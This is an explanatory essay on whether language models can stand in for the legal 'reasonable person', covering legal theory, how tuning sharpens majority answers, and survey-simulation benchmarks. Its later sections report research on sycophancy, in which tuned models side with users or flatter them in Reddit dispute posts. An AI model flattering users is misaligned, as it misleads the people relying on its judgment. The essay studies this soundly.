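# Language Models as Stand-ins for the Legal "Reasonable Person": The Majority Tilt and Its Limits

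## The reasonable person and the case for simulating it

The reasonable person is a hypothetical figure whom courts in England, the United States and other common-law countries use to judge real people. A court compares what someone did, believed or understood with what a reasonable person would have done, believed or understood in the same circumstances. The comparison is most familiar from negligence, the part of tort law (the law of civil wrongs) under which people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. Judges also use it to decide whether two parties have made a contract and what its terms mean, whether a statement is defamatory, and whether fear excuses a crime. In *The Many Faces of the Reasonable Person*, the legal philosopher Gardner counts close to fifty appearances of the figure in United Kingdom legislation since 1957, on subjects as different as sunbeds and stalking.

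Some legal scholars now propose asking a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, what the hypothetical reasonable person would think. Whether that makes sense depends largely on what the reasonable person standard measures, which lawyers have long disagreed about.

Suppose a customer slips on a spill in a grocery shop and sues. No statute says how many minutes the shop has to mop up. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) explain in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* that the shop owes its customers reasonable care, which is more than minimal care and less than extraordinary care. Ten minutes might be too long on a quiet morning with staff standing nearby, but acceptable during a power cut. Lawyers call this kind of requirement a standard, as opposed to a rule. A rule fixes in advance what counts as compliance, such as driving no faster than 45 miles per hour or being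 at least 35 to serve as President of the United States. A standard leaves that judgment to whoever decides the case, usually after the harm has happened.

Textbooks usually trace the reasonable person to *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an 1837 English case about a fire. The trial judge told the jury that the defendant had to act with "such reasonable caution as a prudent man would have exercised". The court rejected a test that would have asked only whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment, and so held people with poor judgment to an external standard. In *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, Tobia (2018) notes that the case refers to a prudent man, not a reasonable one, and that the legal historian Simon Stern traces the idea back to 1703. The court in *Blyth v. Birmingham Waterworks* (1856) did use the term "reasonable man". It defined negligence as failing to do what a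 reasonable man would do when guided by the considerations that ordinarily regulate human affairs.

The early cases use both "prudent," a word of praise, and "ordinarily," a word about frequency. Since then, the argument about what "reasonable" means has been over whether it refers to good conduct or common conduct.

### Three accounts of "reasonable"

On the descriptive account, what is reasonable is what people ordinarily do or think. If most shops clear a spill within ten minutes, then ten minutes is reasonable. Scholars often attribute this account to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes because he wrote in 1881 that life in society requires a certain average of conduct, though Tobia reads him as holding something closer to a mixture. The account is attractive because it gives people fair warning, since nobody has to meet a standard that their neighbours have never heard of. Its weakness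 is that a whole trade can be careless. In a 1932 American decision, Judge Learned Hand granted that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but added that "strictly it is never its measure". Some precautions matter so much that a defendant cannot excuse omitting them by showing that everybody else omits them too.

The normative account starts from that objection. It defines reasonable conduct as what people ought to do, whatever they actually do. An economic version, which also goes back to Hand, holds that a person should take a precaution when its cost is lower than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Gardner defends a more general version, in which the reasonable person is the justified person, someone who acts, believes or feels for reasons that no stronger reasons defeat. On his view, the figure contains no theory of justification, but lets the law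 borrow standards from outside the law, namely those of the judge or jury deciding the case. That makes it extremely useful, but it also lets in their prejudices. Gardner cites the legal scholar Mayo Moran, who found that courts often excused boys who got into danger at play, on the ground that they had reasonably yielded to temptation, but routinely refused girls the same excuse.

The third account mixes the two. A reasonable shopkeeper need not do everything an ideal one would, but following common practice is not enough when that practice is poor. Tobia defends this hybrid view with evidence he gathered by asking people.

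In the most law-like of his three experiments, 217 paid online participants gave figures for thirteen quantities, such as the interest rate on a loan or the notice a landlord gives before entering a flat. One group estimated the average amount, a second the ideal amount and a third the reasonable amount. A fourth group gave the legally reasonable amount after being told to imagine judging in a legal setting, for instance as a juror. For the number of weeks a person waits for a criminal trial, the mean answers were 17.1 for the average, 6.9 for the ideal, 11.0 for the reasonable and 9.6 for the legally reasonable amount. Eleven of the thirteen legally reasonable amounts fell between the average and the ideal, and a statistical model that used both predicted the answers better than a model that used either one alone.

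The pattern has exceptions. When asked what share of its profits a car maker should reasonably spend on extra safety features, people answered 31.6 per cent, well above the 22.2 per cent they thought ideal. In the legal setting, however, the answer was 18.5 per cent, between the ideal and the supposed average. The averages are also only participants' estimates; Tobia did not measure how long defendants really wait. Still, the main finding seems to have held up. Tobia (2026) reviews later studies in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science* and concludes that they favour an intermediate, hybrid notion over the idea that people weigh costs against benefits or the idea that they apply a demanding moral test.

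This matters for anyone who wants to use a program to gauge common opinion, because "common" can refer to what people think is usual or to what they think is reasonable. A program would estimate seventeen weeks if it had learned how long people think defendants usually wait, but ten or eleven if it had learned how long they think a reasonable wait is. Only the second estimate would reflect lay judgment, meaning the judgment of people without legal training, on the question a court has to decide.

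### The missing evidence

Courts rarely have good evidence of lay judgment. Juries supply some, since lay jurors often decide whether conduct was reasonable, but Jaeger (2021), in *The Empirical Reasonable Person*, observed that very little research had examined how they decide. According to *Demystifying the Enigma* (2022), a law review article on the standard, American judges tell jurors to compare the defendant with a reasonably prudent person in the same circumstances and give no further direction. A verdict also covers only the question put to that jury, after each side has framed the facts in its own favor, and most disputes never reach a jury.

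A survey could reach more people, but courts and agencies seldom have one, and *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) collects the reasons why. A 2004 estimate put the cost to the American federal government at $65,000 per survey. A federal agency that wants to question ten or more members of the public must first go through a 60-day comment period and get approval from the Office of Management and Budget. When the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, reviewed its rules on "Made in USA" labels in 2020, its survey of how consumers understood the phrase was 25 years old. Private parties can rehearse a case before a mock jury, but this costs between a few thousand dollars and $60,000.

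That leaves the judge's own sense of what ordinary people think. Judges have years of legal training and practice, and they are far better educated than most of the people whose reactions they have to imagine. Moran remarked that the reasonable person tends to bear "a rather suspicious similarity to the judge". In a 2019 debt-collection case, a federal appeals court acknowledged that federal judges are "not necessarily good proxies" for the unsophisticated consumers whom the statute protects. Arbel also cites research by Michael Pfautz, who found cases in which a judge ended a lawsuit because no reasonable jury could find for one of the parties, an appeals court revived it, and a real jury then found for that party.

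### Arbel's argument

A language model is a program that has learned to predict the next piece of a text by training on more text than any person could read. Social scientists have begun to put survey or experimental questions to such models instead of human participants. This method, called silicon sampling, is fast and costs very little. American judges have started to think about related uses. In 2024 Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered whether models might help interpret legal texts. He had first thought the idea ludicrous, but had since moved to "a pretty firm 'maybe'".

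Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, gives a reason to expect good answers from language models in an article that first appeared in 2025 and that he revised in February 2026. The reason is the models' "majoritarian bent", also called the majority tilt, which means that a model gives the most common answer more often than people do.

The argument for using a language model to simulate the reasonable person rests on how models are trained. A model first learns to make fewer errors in predicting text, and because common patterns affect this training more than rare ones, the model comes to favour the common over the unusual. Developers then apply preference tuning, further training that makes the model favour the answers that human or AI raters prefer, which brings it closer to what people in general like and accept. Both stages move the model towards widely held views. That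 would be a fault for many purposes, but a court that wants to know what an ordinary person would think needs those views rather than a brilliant or eccentric answer.

Arbel argues that a language model can do more than reproduce textbook definitions of reasonable care. One version of Meta's Llama 3 has 70 billion adjustable numbers and was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), or about 214 tokens for every number. He reasons that the model cannot have memorised all that text and must have compressed it into general patterns, which might then apply to a spill that nobody has ever written about. He grants that the patterns could be crude or wrong, so he ran experiments. In scenarios about negligence, consent and hidden fees, he found that models mostly shifted their judgments in the same direction as people when the facts changed, though often by a different amount.

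Arbel sees an advantage in the low quality of much of the training text. Comment sections and social media show how people argue about blame when no lawyer is present, and a model trained on them may reflect lay opinion better than a judge who has spent three years in law school and decades among colleagues. He accepts that a good survey would be more precise than a model, but most cases have no survey, so the realistic alternative is a judge's guess. Under his proposal, judges would still decide cases and would consult a model much as they consult a dictionary. The parties would learn which model the judge used and how the question was worded, so that they could challenge both.

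I'd be too quick to grant every step.

The views people write most often are not always the views most people hold, and the raters whose preferences shape a model are not a random sample of the public. So even if the tilt is real, it could favor views that differ from ordinary opinion.

Arbel himself warns of a different danger, which would remain even if the tilt worked perfectly. A model that favors majority views will repeat the majority's defaults, including the bad ones. Feminist legal scholars have long argued that the supposedly neutral reasonable person was in practice a reasonable man, and that courts treated the dominant group's experience as the baseline for everyone. If most of a model's training text treats reckless play as natural in boys and surprising in girls, the model will probably reproduce the double standard that Moran found in the courts, and a judge may mistake the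 result for neutral evidence. A model trained on older text will also keep reproducing older views after public opinion has changed.

Partly for this reason, Arbel sorts legal tests into three groups, which follow the three accounts of reasonableness. Descriptive tests concern what people in fact think or understand, such as whether an advertisement would mislead a reasonable consumer or what a word in a statute ordinarily means. He sees the strongest case for using a model here, because the legal question is itself a question about people. Normative tests concern what people ought to do, or what the law should protect. He puts Hand's cost comparison in this group, along with constitutional tests of reasonableness, which often protect people against the majority. Patel and colleagues add an example from antitrust law, where the ban on "unreasonable" restraints of trade does not necessarily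 follow ordinary citizens' views of competition. A model's answer cannot settle such a case, though Arbel thinks it could make a court more open about its reasoning. If a judge rules that no reasonable person would have found a police search coercive, and a simulation of the community suggests that many would, the judge could admit to making a choice of values.

Hybrid tests combine factual and normative questions, and Arbel counts most of negligence, consent and contract interpretation among them. He would let a model inform the factual half and leave the normative half to human judgment. This division can be hard to apply because the judge's framing of the test can determine whether lay opinion is important evidence or nearly irrelevant. The grocery spill is a hybrid case if the court asks what a careful shopkeeper would and should have done, but a normative one if the court only weighs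 the cost of an extra cleaner against the risk of a fall.

Suppose a court uses a model to estimate how soon the shop should have cleaned up, and gets ten minutes. Before relying on that number, the court would need to answer four questions. Would most people give the same answer? If people's answers range from two minutes to an hour, do the model's answers vary in the same way, or are they always ten? Does the number reflect the majority view among shoppers, shopkeepers, or the people who write most of the text on the internet? Does the legal test call for a majority view at all, or could the shop be liable even if nearly everyone thought ten minutes was fine?

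## How training pushes models toward common answers

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, a program draws one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Developers start by training a base model, which only predicts text. They run it over books, websites and forum posts, compare its prediction at each point with the token that follows, and adjust the model's internal numbers to make that token more probable.

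Arbel traces part of the majority tilt to this first stage, but prediction alone favours answers only in proportion to how common they are. Most of the tilt comes later, from the tuning that turns a model into an assistant and the settings people use to run it.

### Prediction and temperature

Suppose the training text contains many sentences of the form "A shop should clean up a spill within ... minutes." Sixty per cent of the writers put "ten", 30 per cent put "five" and 10 per cent put "thirty". Developers score the model's predictions with a formula called cross-entropy loss. For one sentence, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word the writer used. A model that was certain of the right word has a loss of zero, and the loss grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The average over all the sentences is

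loss = −(0.6 × ln *a* + 0.3 × ln *b* + 0.1 × ln *c*)

where *a*, *b* and *c* are the model's probabilities for "ten", "five" and "thirty".

A model that puts nearly all its probability on the most common answer, giving "ten" 98 per cent and the other two answers 1 per cent each, has a loss of about 1.85, because it gives so little probability to the answers that end the other 40 per cent of sentences. A model that gives the three answers 60, 30 and 10 per cent, as in the text, has a loss of about 0.90, the lowest possible. Whatever the split, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those in the text. This is because the loss equals a fixed amount, which depends on how varied the text is, plus the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the text and the model. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is zero only when the two match.

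So a base model that had learned this perfectly would answer "ten" about 600 times in a thousand, giving the common answer no more than its share. Real base models are less accurate. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked three small base models to answer in stated proportions, such as A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, and collected 200 answers for each of five targets. On average, about a fifth of the answers would have had to change to match the target proportions.

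The tilt can begin as soon as somebody runs the model. Most programs have a setting called temperature, which changes the probabilities just before the program draws an answer. The program raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability, so 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which rescale to about 78, 20 and 2 per cent. "Ten" rises from 60 to 78 per cent, and "thirty" falls from 10 to 2 per cent. At temperatures close to zero, the program almost always picks "ten".

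A court might well want a low temperature so that both parties could repeat the question and get the same answer, but this consistency would come from removing the minority answers. The effect is easy to see and undo with one-word answers. It is harder to predict for a longer reply as a whole, because the program applies the temperature separately at every token.

### Preference tuning

A base model is awkward to use because it continues the text it is given, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Developers usually train it next on example conversations, a stage called supervised fine-tuning, and then on people's preferences. The best-known method for the last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), described in the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026).

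It starts with paired comparisons. A rater reads a prompt and two replies, and picks the better reply. Developers use many such choices to train a second program, the reward model, which gives any reply a score. The usual way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B))

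Here *r*A and *r*B are the scores of the two replies. The probability that a rater prefers A is one half when the scores are equal and 80 per cent when A's score is higher by about 1.39. Developers fit the scores by minimising a logarithmic loss like the one used for predicting words, so with enough comparisons the fitted probabilities match the raters' real split. If a share *p* of raters prefers A, *r*A − *r*B will be ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). At this stage the scores still reflect the minority's preferences, because the size of the gap depends on the share of raters who disagreed.

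The language model then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model to earn higher scores. If they pursued the score alone, the model would end up giving only the top-scoring reply, however small its lead. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with:

maximise: average score − β × KL divergence from the starting model

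The weight β (beta) sets how much the penalty counts. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the main alternative to RLHF, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. In theory, DPO and RLHF have the same best solution.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out what that solution does to a disagreement among raters. The best tuned model gives each reply a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(*r*/β). Dividing the expression for A by the expression for B gives

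tuned odds = base odds × e^((*r*A − *r*B)/β)

The gap between the scores is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so this becomes

tuned odds = base odds × (*p*/(1 − *p*))^(1/β)

The base odds are the odds of A against B before preference tuning. Developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so tuning raises the raters' odds to a power (1/β) between 10 and 100. For example, suppose A and B were equally likely before tuning and β is 0.1. If 80 per cent of raters prefer A, their odds are 4 to 1, and 4 to the tenth power is about a million. The tuned model would give B about once in a million answers, although a fifth of the raters preferred it. A 55/45 split among raters would become about 88/12 in the model's answers.

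The formula gives these probabilities for the preferred answer when the base odds are equal:

| Raters who prefer the answer | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

If the starting model gives two answers equal odds, tuning at β = 0.1 sharpens the raters' split as much as a temperature of 0.1 would sharpen a model's probabilities. A strong initial preference for one answer can still outweigh a narrow vote for the other. If the starting model gave A only one chance in ten, a 55/45 vote for A would raise it to about 45 per cent, and B would still be more likely.

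The derivation assumes that training reaches the best possible solution, which real training only approaches. It also assumes that raters split on the answer itself. Two replies about a spill usually differ in length, tone and clarity as well as in the number of minutes, so the raters' choices may have little to do with the number. Some disagreement is also error. In one widely used set of comparisons, raters disagreed 37 per cent of the time, and Slocum and colleagues note that researchers attribute much of this to random noise. Sharpening does some good when disagreement comes from error, just as a majority vote among careless markers is more reliable than a single marker. A court would have trouble telling whether tuning had removed mistakes or real differences of opinion.

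Measurements on real models fit the direction of the result, but they suggest that preference tuning is only part of the cause. Jang and colleagues followed OLMo-2, whose developers have released every stage of its training. Its average error on the five targets was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after a last round of reinforcement learning, so DPO accounts for a little under half of the increase. The error also rose in Mistral-7B, from 0.20 to 0.45, though its developers describe supervised fine-tuning and no RLHF. More training alone does not seem to be the reason, since a version of another model trained on trillions more tokens, but no instructions, did about as well as that model's base version.

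The same researchers found an extreme case in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. When they asked it to answer A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B, so it was identifying the more common answer. But when they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78 per cent of calls, although every number should have been equally likely. A model can therefore repeat one answer consistently even when no majority supports it. A user could not easily fix this with the temperature setting. On some targets, the model's preference for its top answer was so strong that recovering a 70/30 split would have taken a temperature of about 17, and the highest available setting was 2.

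Researchers disagree about which part of the training goal causes the collapse. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) blames the pursuit of the highest average score and treats the penalty as a way to limit the collapse that developers must tune carefully. These explanations differ less than they appear to, because the formula would leave only the top-scoring answer without any penalty, and would reproduce the raters' split with β at 1 if the base odds were equal. Developers rarely set β anywhere near 1, since a heavy penalty would also keep the model close to its untuned state.

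Slocum and colleagues propose to separate these two effects. KL divergence has two parts, one that measures how varied the tuned model's answers are (its entropy) and one that measures how unlikely the starting model would have found them. Standard tuning gives both parts the weight β. Their method gives the variety part its own weight, α, and the odds become

tuned odds = (base odds)^(β/α) × (*p*/(1 − *p*))^(1/α)

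When α is 1 and the base odds are equal, an 80/20 split among raters stays 80/20. In experiments on versions of Mistral-7B, the method produced more varied replies than standard DPO and reduced their quality less than raising the temperature did. But quality fell as α rose, and the best results came between ordinary tuning and full proportionality. A developer who wants a good assistant therefore has a reason to keep some of the tilt.

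### Compromise and familiarity

With three or more possible replies, the one that scores highest may not be the one most raters like best. Halpern and colleagues present a proof that, under ideal conditions, Bradley-Terry training ranks replies by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory that here means the chance that a random rater prefers a reply to a randomly drawn alternative. When the loss is at its lowest, each reply's predicted win rate, averaged over the alternatives, must equal its actual average win rate. Otherwise, a small change in the reply's score would lower the loss further. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, the scores must rank the replies in the same order as their actual win rates.

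In a hypothetical example, raters compare three replies about the spill: ten minutes, twenty minutes and an hour. Fifty-five per cent rank them in that order. The other 45 per cent find ten minutes far too strict, and rank twenty first, an hour second and ten last. Ten minutes therefore wins 55 per cent of its comparisons with each of the others. Twenty minutes wins only 45 per cent against ten, but every rater prefers it to an hour, so its average win rate is 72.5 per cent. The reward model will score twenty minutes highest, although most raters would choose ten.

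An answer that few people strongly object to may be an attractive guide to what is reasonable, but it is different from the majority's answer. It also depends on which other answers it was compared with. Without "an hour" among the options, ten minutes would have won by 55 to 45. A language model usually generates the options, and it may produce a dozen paraphrases of one answer and a single version of another. Halpern and colleagues warn that these near-duplicates can change the scores.

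Many developers also reduce the raters' choices on each pair to the majority's choice before they train the reward model. Ten minutes would then win, since most raters prefer it in both of its pairs. But the reward model would be trained on the same label whether the vote was 55 to 45 or 95 to 5.

Raters can push a model toward common answers even when they have no opinion about the question. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested for typicality bias, a preference for text that sounds familiar. They took 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had marked as equally correct, with both replies in a pair answering the same prompt, and used two large base models to measure how predictable each reply was. Raters tended to find the more predictable reply more helpful. The estimated weight of predictability in their ratings was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other,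 both clearly above zero.

Zhang and colleagues then added this bias to the reward. If a reply's score is its true quality plus a weight α times the logarithm of its base probability (this α is unrelated to the one in Slocum's method), tuning raises the base probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. Suppose that "ten", "five" and "thirty" are equally good answers as far as raters can tell, and that α equals β. The power is 2, and tuning turns 60/30/10 into 78/20/2, as a temperature of 0.5 did. The measured weights are several times larger than the usual β, but they can't be used directly in the formula because the researchers measured predictability per token and the formula uses the probability of the whole reply.

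Typicality bias is a second source of the tilt. It magnifies whatever was already common in the training text, while the effect Slocum found magnifies whatever raters prefer. If the text and the raters both reflect the public, both effects push the model toward the majority view, which is what a court is looking for.

### Why the favoured answer may not be the public's

How often a view appears in training text depends on how much its holders write as well as how many of them there are. People who write nothing about a subject are not represented. Suppose that 70 out of 100 shoppers think it is fine to leave a spill for ten minutes and write one comment each, while the other 30 are furious and write five each. The angry minority writes 150 of the 220 comments, or 68 per cent. A base model that learned these proportions perfectly would express the minority view more often than the majority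 view, and tuning could make it express almost nothing else.

A model's answers can closely follow how often things appear in text. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to name an American state, the models kept returning a few, such as California and Texas. When the researchers asked for several states with a probability for each, Claude 4 Sonnet's probabilities came close to how often each state appeared in a large collection of training text. Those frequencies are a fair record of how much people write about each state, but they shouldn't be used to decide which state has the most residents or which one people like best.

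In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) contrasts the few thousand raters whose preferences shape a model with the billions of people who use it. She describes the raters in current datasets as mostly English-speaking, Western and educated, and says even well-funded projects collect at most hundreds of thousands of judgments. She is arguing for models that adapt to each user, and her account of the raters draws on other people's research. If 55 per cent of the raters but only 45 per cent of the public prefer an answer, tuning at β = 0.1 can amplify the raters' preference until the model gives that answer 88 per cent of the time.

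Even a perfect sample of raters would be answering a different question from a court's, because they choose the better reply. A rater who thinks five minutes is the right limit may still prefer a clear, polite reply that recommends ten. Raters may also find several answers acceptable but have to choose one. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) dropped the forced choice. They asked 20 Malaysians to judge replies to questions on which Malaysians might differ. Each question had three replies and three raters, who could accept as many replies as they liked. On 85 of the 107 questions (79 per cent), at least two replies were each accepted by two or more of the three raters.

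Keeping only the most accepted reply to each question would have exaggerated position A's lead over position C. Majorities accepted the replies in position A on 79 questions and those in position C on 73, but under this rule A would have won 57 questions and C only 14.

The researchers suggest that the discarded replies often reflect coherent local or cultural viewpoints. The 79 per cent figure is weak evidence for that, because participants accepted about 65 per cent of all replies, and raters accepting replies at random at that rate would produce two or more majority-backed replies on about 80 per cent of the questions. The figure does show how much a forced choice can leave out. Someone who picks ten minutes over twenty may also find twenty acceptable, and negligence law often depends more on where the acceptable range ends than on which point within it people prefer.

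Developers also shape models with written principles. In a method called constitutional AI, a model compares replies against a list of rules, and its judgments replace some of the human comparisons. Halpern and colleagues point out that such a list already combines many people's values, and that somebody must still decide what to do when two principles conflict. A developer might reasonably tell a model to present both sides of a dispute, or to be slow to blame anyone. Either instruction could change the model's answer about a careless shopkeeper even if public opinion stayed the same.

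The last problem is that tuning can reward a model for agreeing with the user, a tendency called sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace it to the raters. If raters favour replies that affirm a user's mistaken belief, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and the language model then learns to agree. They prove that light tuning increases agreement whenever agreeing replies score higher on average than replies that correct the user. Under heavier tuning the highest scores matter most, so a few very high-scoring agreeing replies can increase agreement even if corrections score higher on average.

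The same analysis shows that the effect is largest where the starting model is undecided. By the formula for two answers, at β = 0.1, a 55/45 preference for agreement would raise a model's rate of agreement from 50 to 88 per cent, but a model that started at 1 per cent would reach only 7 per cent. A model is therefore unlikely to agree with a user who names the wrong capital of France. But a starting model might be evenly divided on whether a shopkeeper acted reasonably, and a lawyer who asks why a client's conduct was reasonable gives the model an answer to agree with.

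On the Reddit forum Am I the Asshole, people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, and other users vote on the comments. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts whose writers the crowd had blamed. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51 per cent of cases. A model with a simple pull towards the common view should have agreed with the crowd much more often.

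The researchers also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom read replies to an invented quarrel while others discussed a real one with a chatbot. In both, people rated the flattering replies about 9 per cent higher in quality, which suggests how ratings could teach a model to flatter. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, found the same tilt toward flattery in datasets that developers use for preference tuning.

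However, flattery may not explain most of the gap in newer models. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) used 1,892 posts from the same collection. GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with the crowd that the writer was in the wrong on 949 posts, Claude Sonnet 5 on 869 and Gemini 3.7 Flash on 975, or roughly half in each case. Llama 4 Scout, an older open model, agreed on only 350.

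The researchers then retold each story in the third person, so that the model was no longer responding to the writer. If the models had been flattering the writer, they should have become harsher. For the three newer models, harsher verdicts were no more common than milder ones, and only Llama 4 Scout shifted noticeably towards blame. The newer models apparently disagreed with the crowd for some other reason, perhaps a general reluctance to blame people. A court could describe a dispute in neutral terms and still get an answer that the crowd would reject.

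Neutral wording would also help because instructions about tone can change the verdict. When Isley and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash to engage more warmly with the writer's point of view, both models sided with the writer more often. The researchers avoided most of this shift by having the model judge first and soften the wording afterwards.

The crowd's verdict is a doubtful measure of public opinion. It comes from the top-voted comment on one website, and Cheng, Lee and colleagues note that it probably reflects American norms. Isley and colleagues asked 200 American adults to judge some of the posts. When the top comment and a model had both blamed the writer of a post, participants still thought the writer was not in the wrong 27 per cent of the time.

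## Survey simulation: accurate on consensus, weak on disagreement

A properly sampled survey measures public opinion better than a Reddit vote, and social scientists have been checking language models against surveys for several years. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) traces the term "silicon sample" to Argyle and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that a model given people's demographic details could reproduce overall patterns in American political surveys. But Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA, a test made from Pew Research Center polls, and found that models' answers were closer to the opinions of some groups than of others. In 2024 Bisbee and colleagues reported that ChatGPT's simulated answers varied less than real people's.

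These studies used different questions and measures, so their results were hard to compare. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, October 2025) put 20 existing datasets into one format and ran 45 models on them. Some of the questions ask for political opinions, while others ask people to choose between lotteries, rate jokes or decide whether to divert a runaway train. One part has 7,167 questions about broad populations, such as people in the United States. The other has 6,343 test cases about specific groups, such as people aged 30 to 49, on which the leading models did somewhat worse. The model reads a description of a population and predicts how its answers divide, which resembles the task a court would set, although none of the datasets is about legal reasonableness.

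### Scoring a model against a blind guess

SimBench measures error by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to move from one option to another before the model's prediction matched the human result. It then compares the model's distance with that of a uniform guess, which gives every option the same share:

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance from people / uniform guess's distance from people)

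A perfect prediction scores 100, a prediction no better than the uniform guess scores 0, and a worse one scores below zero.

Suppose 70 per cent of people think it was reasonable to leave the spill for ten minutes and 30 per cent think it wasn't, but the model predicts 95 and 5. The model's distance is 0.25. A 50/50 guess, which requires no knowledge, has a distance of 0.20, so the model scores 100 × (1 − 0.25/0.20), or −25. The score is negative because the model's prediction was further off than the 50/50 guess, even though it had the right majority.

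If people split 95/5 and the model predicts 99/1, its distance is 0.04. The uniform guess is off by 0.45, so the model scores about 91. The model exaggerates the majority in both examples, but it has little room to do so when nearly everyone agrees.

The formula fails when people split evenly, because the uniform guess is then exactly right and its distance is zero. Hu and colleagues therefore calculate their published scores by dividing by the uniform guess's average distance over the whole dataset. That average was 0.335 across the broad-population questions. With that denominator, the two examples would score about 25 and 88, a smaller but still wide gap.

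The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80. GPT-4.1 scored 34.55, most of the 45 models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. Claude's predictions put about 19 of every 100 answers on the wrong option, compared with 35 for the uniform guess.

Scores also depended on the subject. The best models reached about 60 on the American opinion questions in OpinionQA. They did worse on moral dilemmas and risky choices, and often worse than a uniform guess on jokes, conspiracy beliefs and agreement with manipulative attitudes. Hu and colleagues suspect that safety training makes models reluctant to express conspiracy beliefs or manipulative attitudes. A court that asks a model how ordinary people would judge a hard moral choice should therefore expect a less accurate answer than a pollster who asks one about the economy.

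Larger models did better. Meta's Llama 3.1 assistants scored −0.15 with 8 billion parameters, 16.56 with 70 billion and 28.40 with 405 billion. Extra reasoning time made little difference. Claude's score fell from 40.80 to 39.46 when it reasoned before answering, and that of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 27.77 to 28.99 with more effort. Hu and colleagues guess that this is because step-by-step reasoning produces more rational answers than people's quick judgments.

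### What tuning gains and loses

Hu and colleagues' main finding comes from comparing 13 base models, each with the instruction-tuned assistant made from it. They sorted the questions by how much people disagreed, using entropy, which is 0 when everybody gives the same answer and 1 when the answers divide evenly. On the questions with the most agreement, tuning raised scores by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew and vanished at an entropy of about 0.8, roughly a 76 to 24 split on a yes-or-no question. On the most divided questions, the tuned models did worse than the base models.

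Tuning narrows a model's answers, so the researchers estimated how much of its effect on the score came from that loss of spread. They fitted two regressions, controlling for the dataset, the model family and the amount of human disagreement. In the first, tuning lowered the entropy of a model's predictions by 0.11. In the second, each extra unit of entropy was associated with a score 15.60 points higher. Multiplying the two unrounded estimates gives a loss of 1.74 points. With entropy held constant, tuned models scored 6.46 points higher, so the net effect of tuning was a gain of 4.72 points.

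Hu and colleagues attribute the 6.46 points mainly to better instruction-following. But the figure reflects every difference between base and tuned models except spread, including how the researchers collected the answers. They used the next-token probability of each option for base models and asked tuned models to write out percentages. When they used token probabilities for tuned models instead, the scores dropped sharply, in many cases far below zero. Some of the 6.46 points may therefore come from asking for written percentages, and even 40.80 includes that benefit.

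The base models' advantage on divided questions may also mean less than it seems. When people split almost evenly, a uniform guess is almost right, so a model can score well by spreading its answers widely, even if it has no information about the dispute. A judge would gain little by switching to the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which scored 1.21 overall, barely better than the uniform guess, while the tuned version scored 16.56.

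### Simulating one person at a time

The models in SimBench date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones still vary too little in their answers when researchers have them play survey participants one by one. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, with people. When the same personality question came up twice, people repeated their answer about 73 per cent of the time, and seven of the nine models repeated theirs more often. On an eleven-point question about immigration, people in a British survey used every point, while GPT-5.6 Sol used only points 6 to 10.

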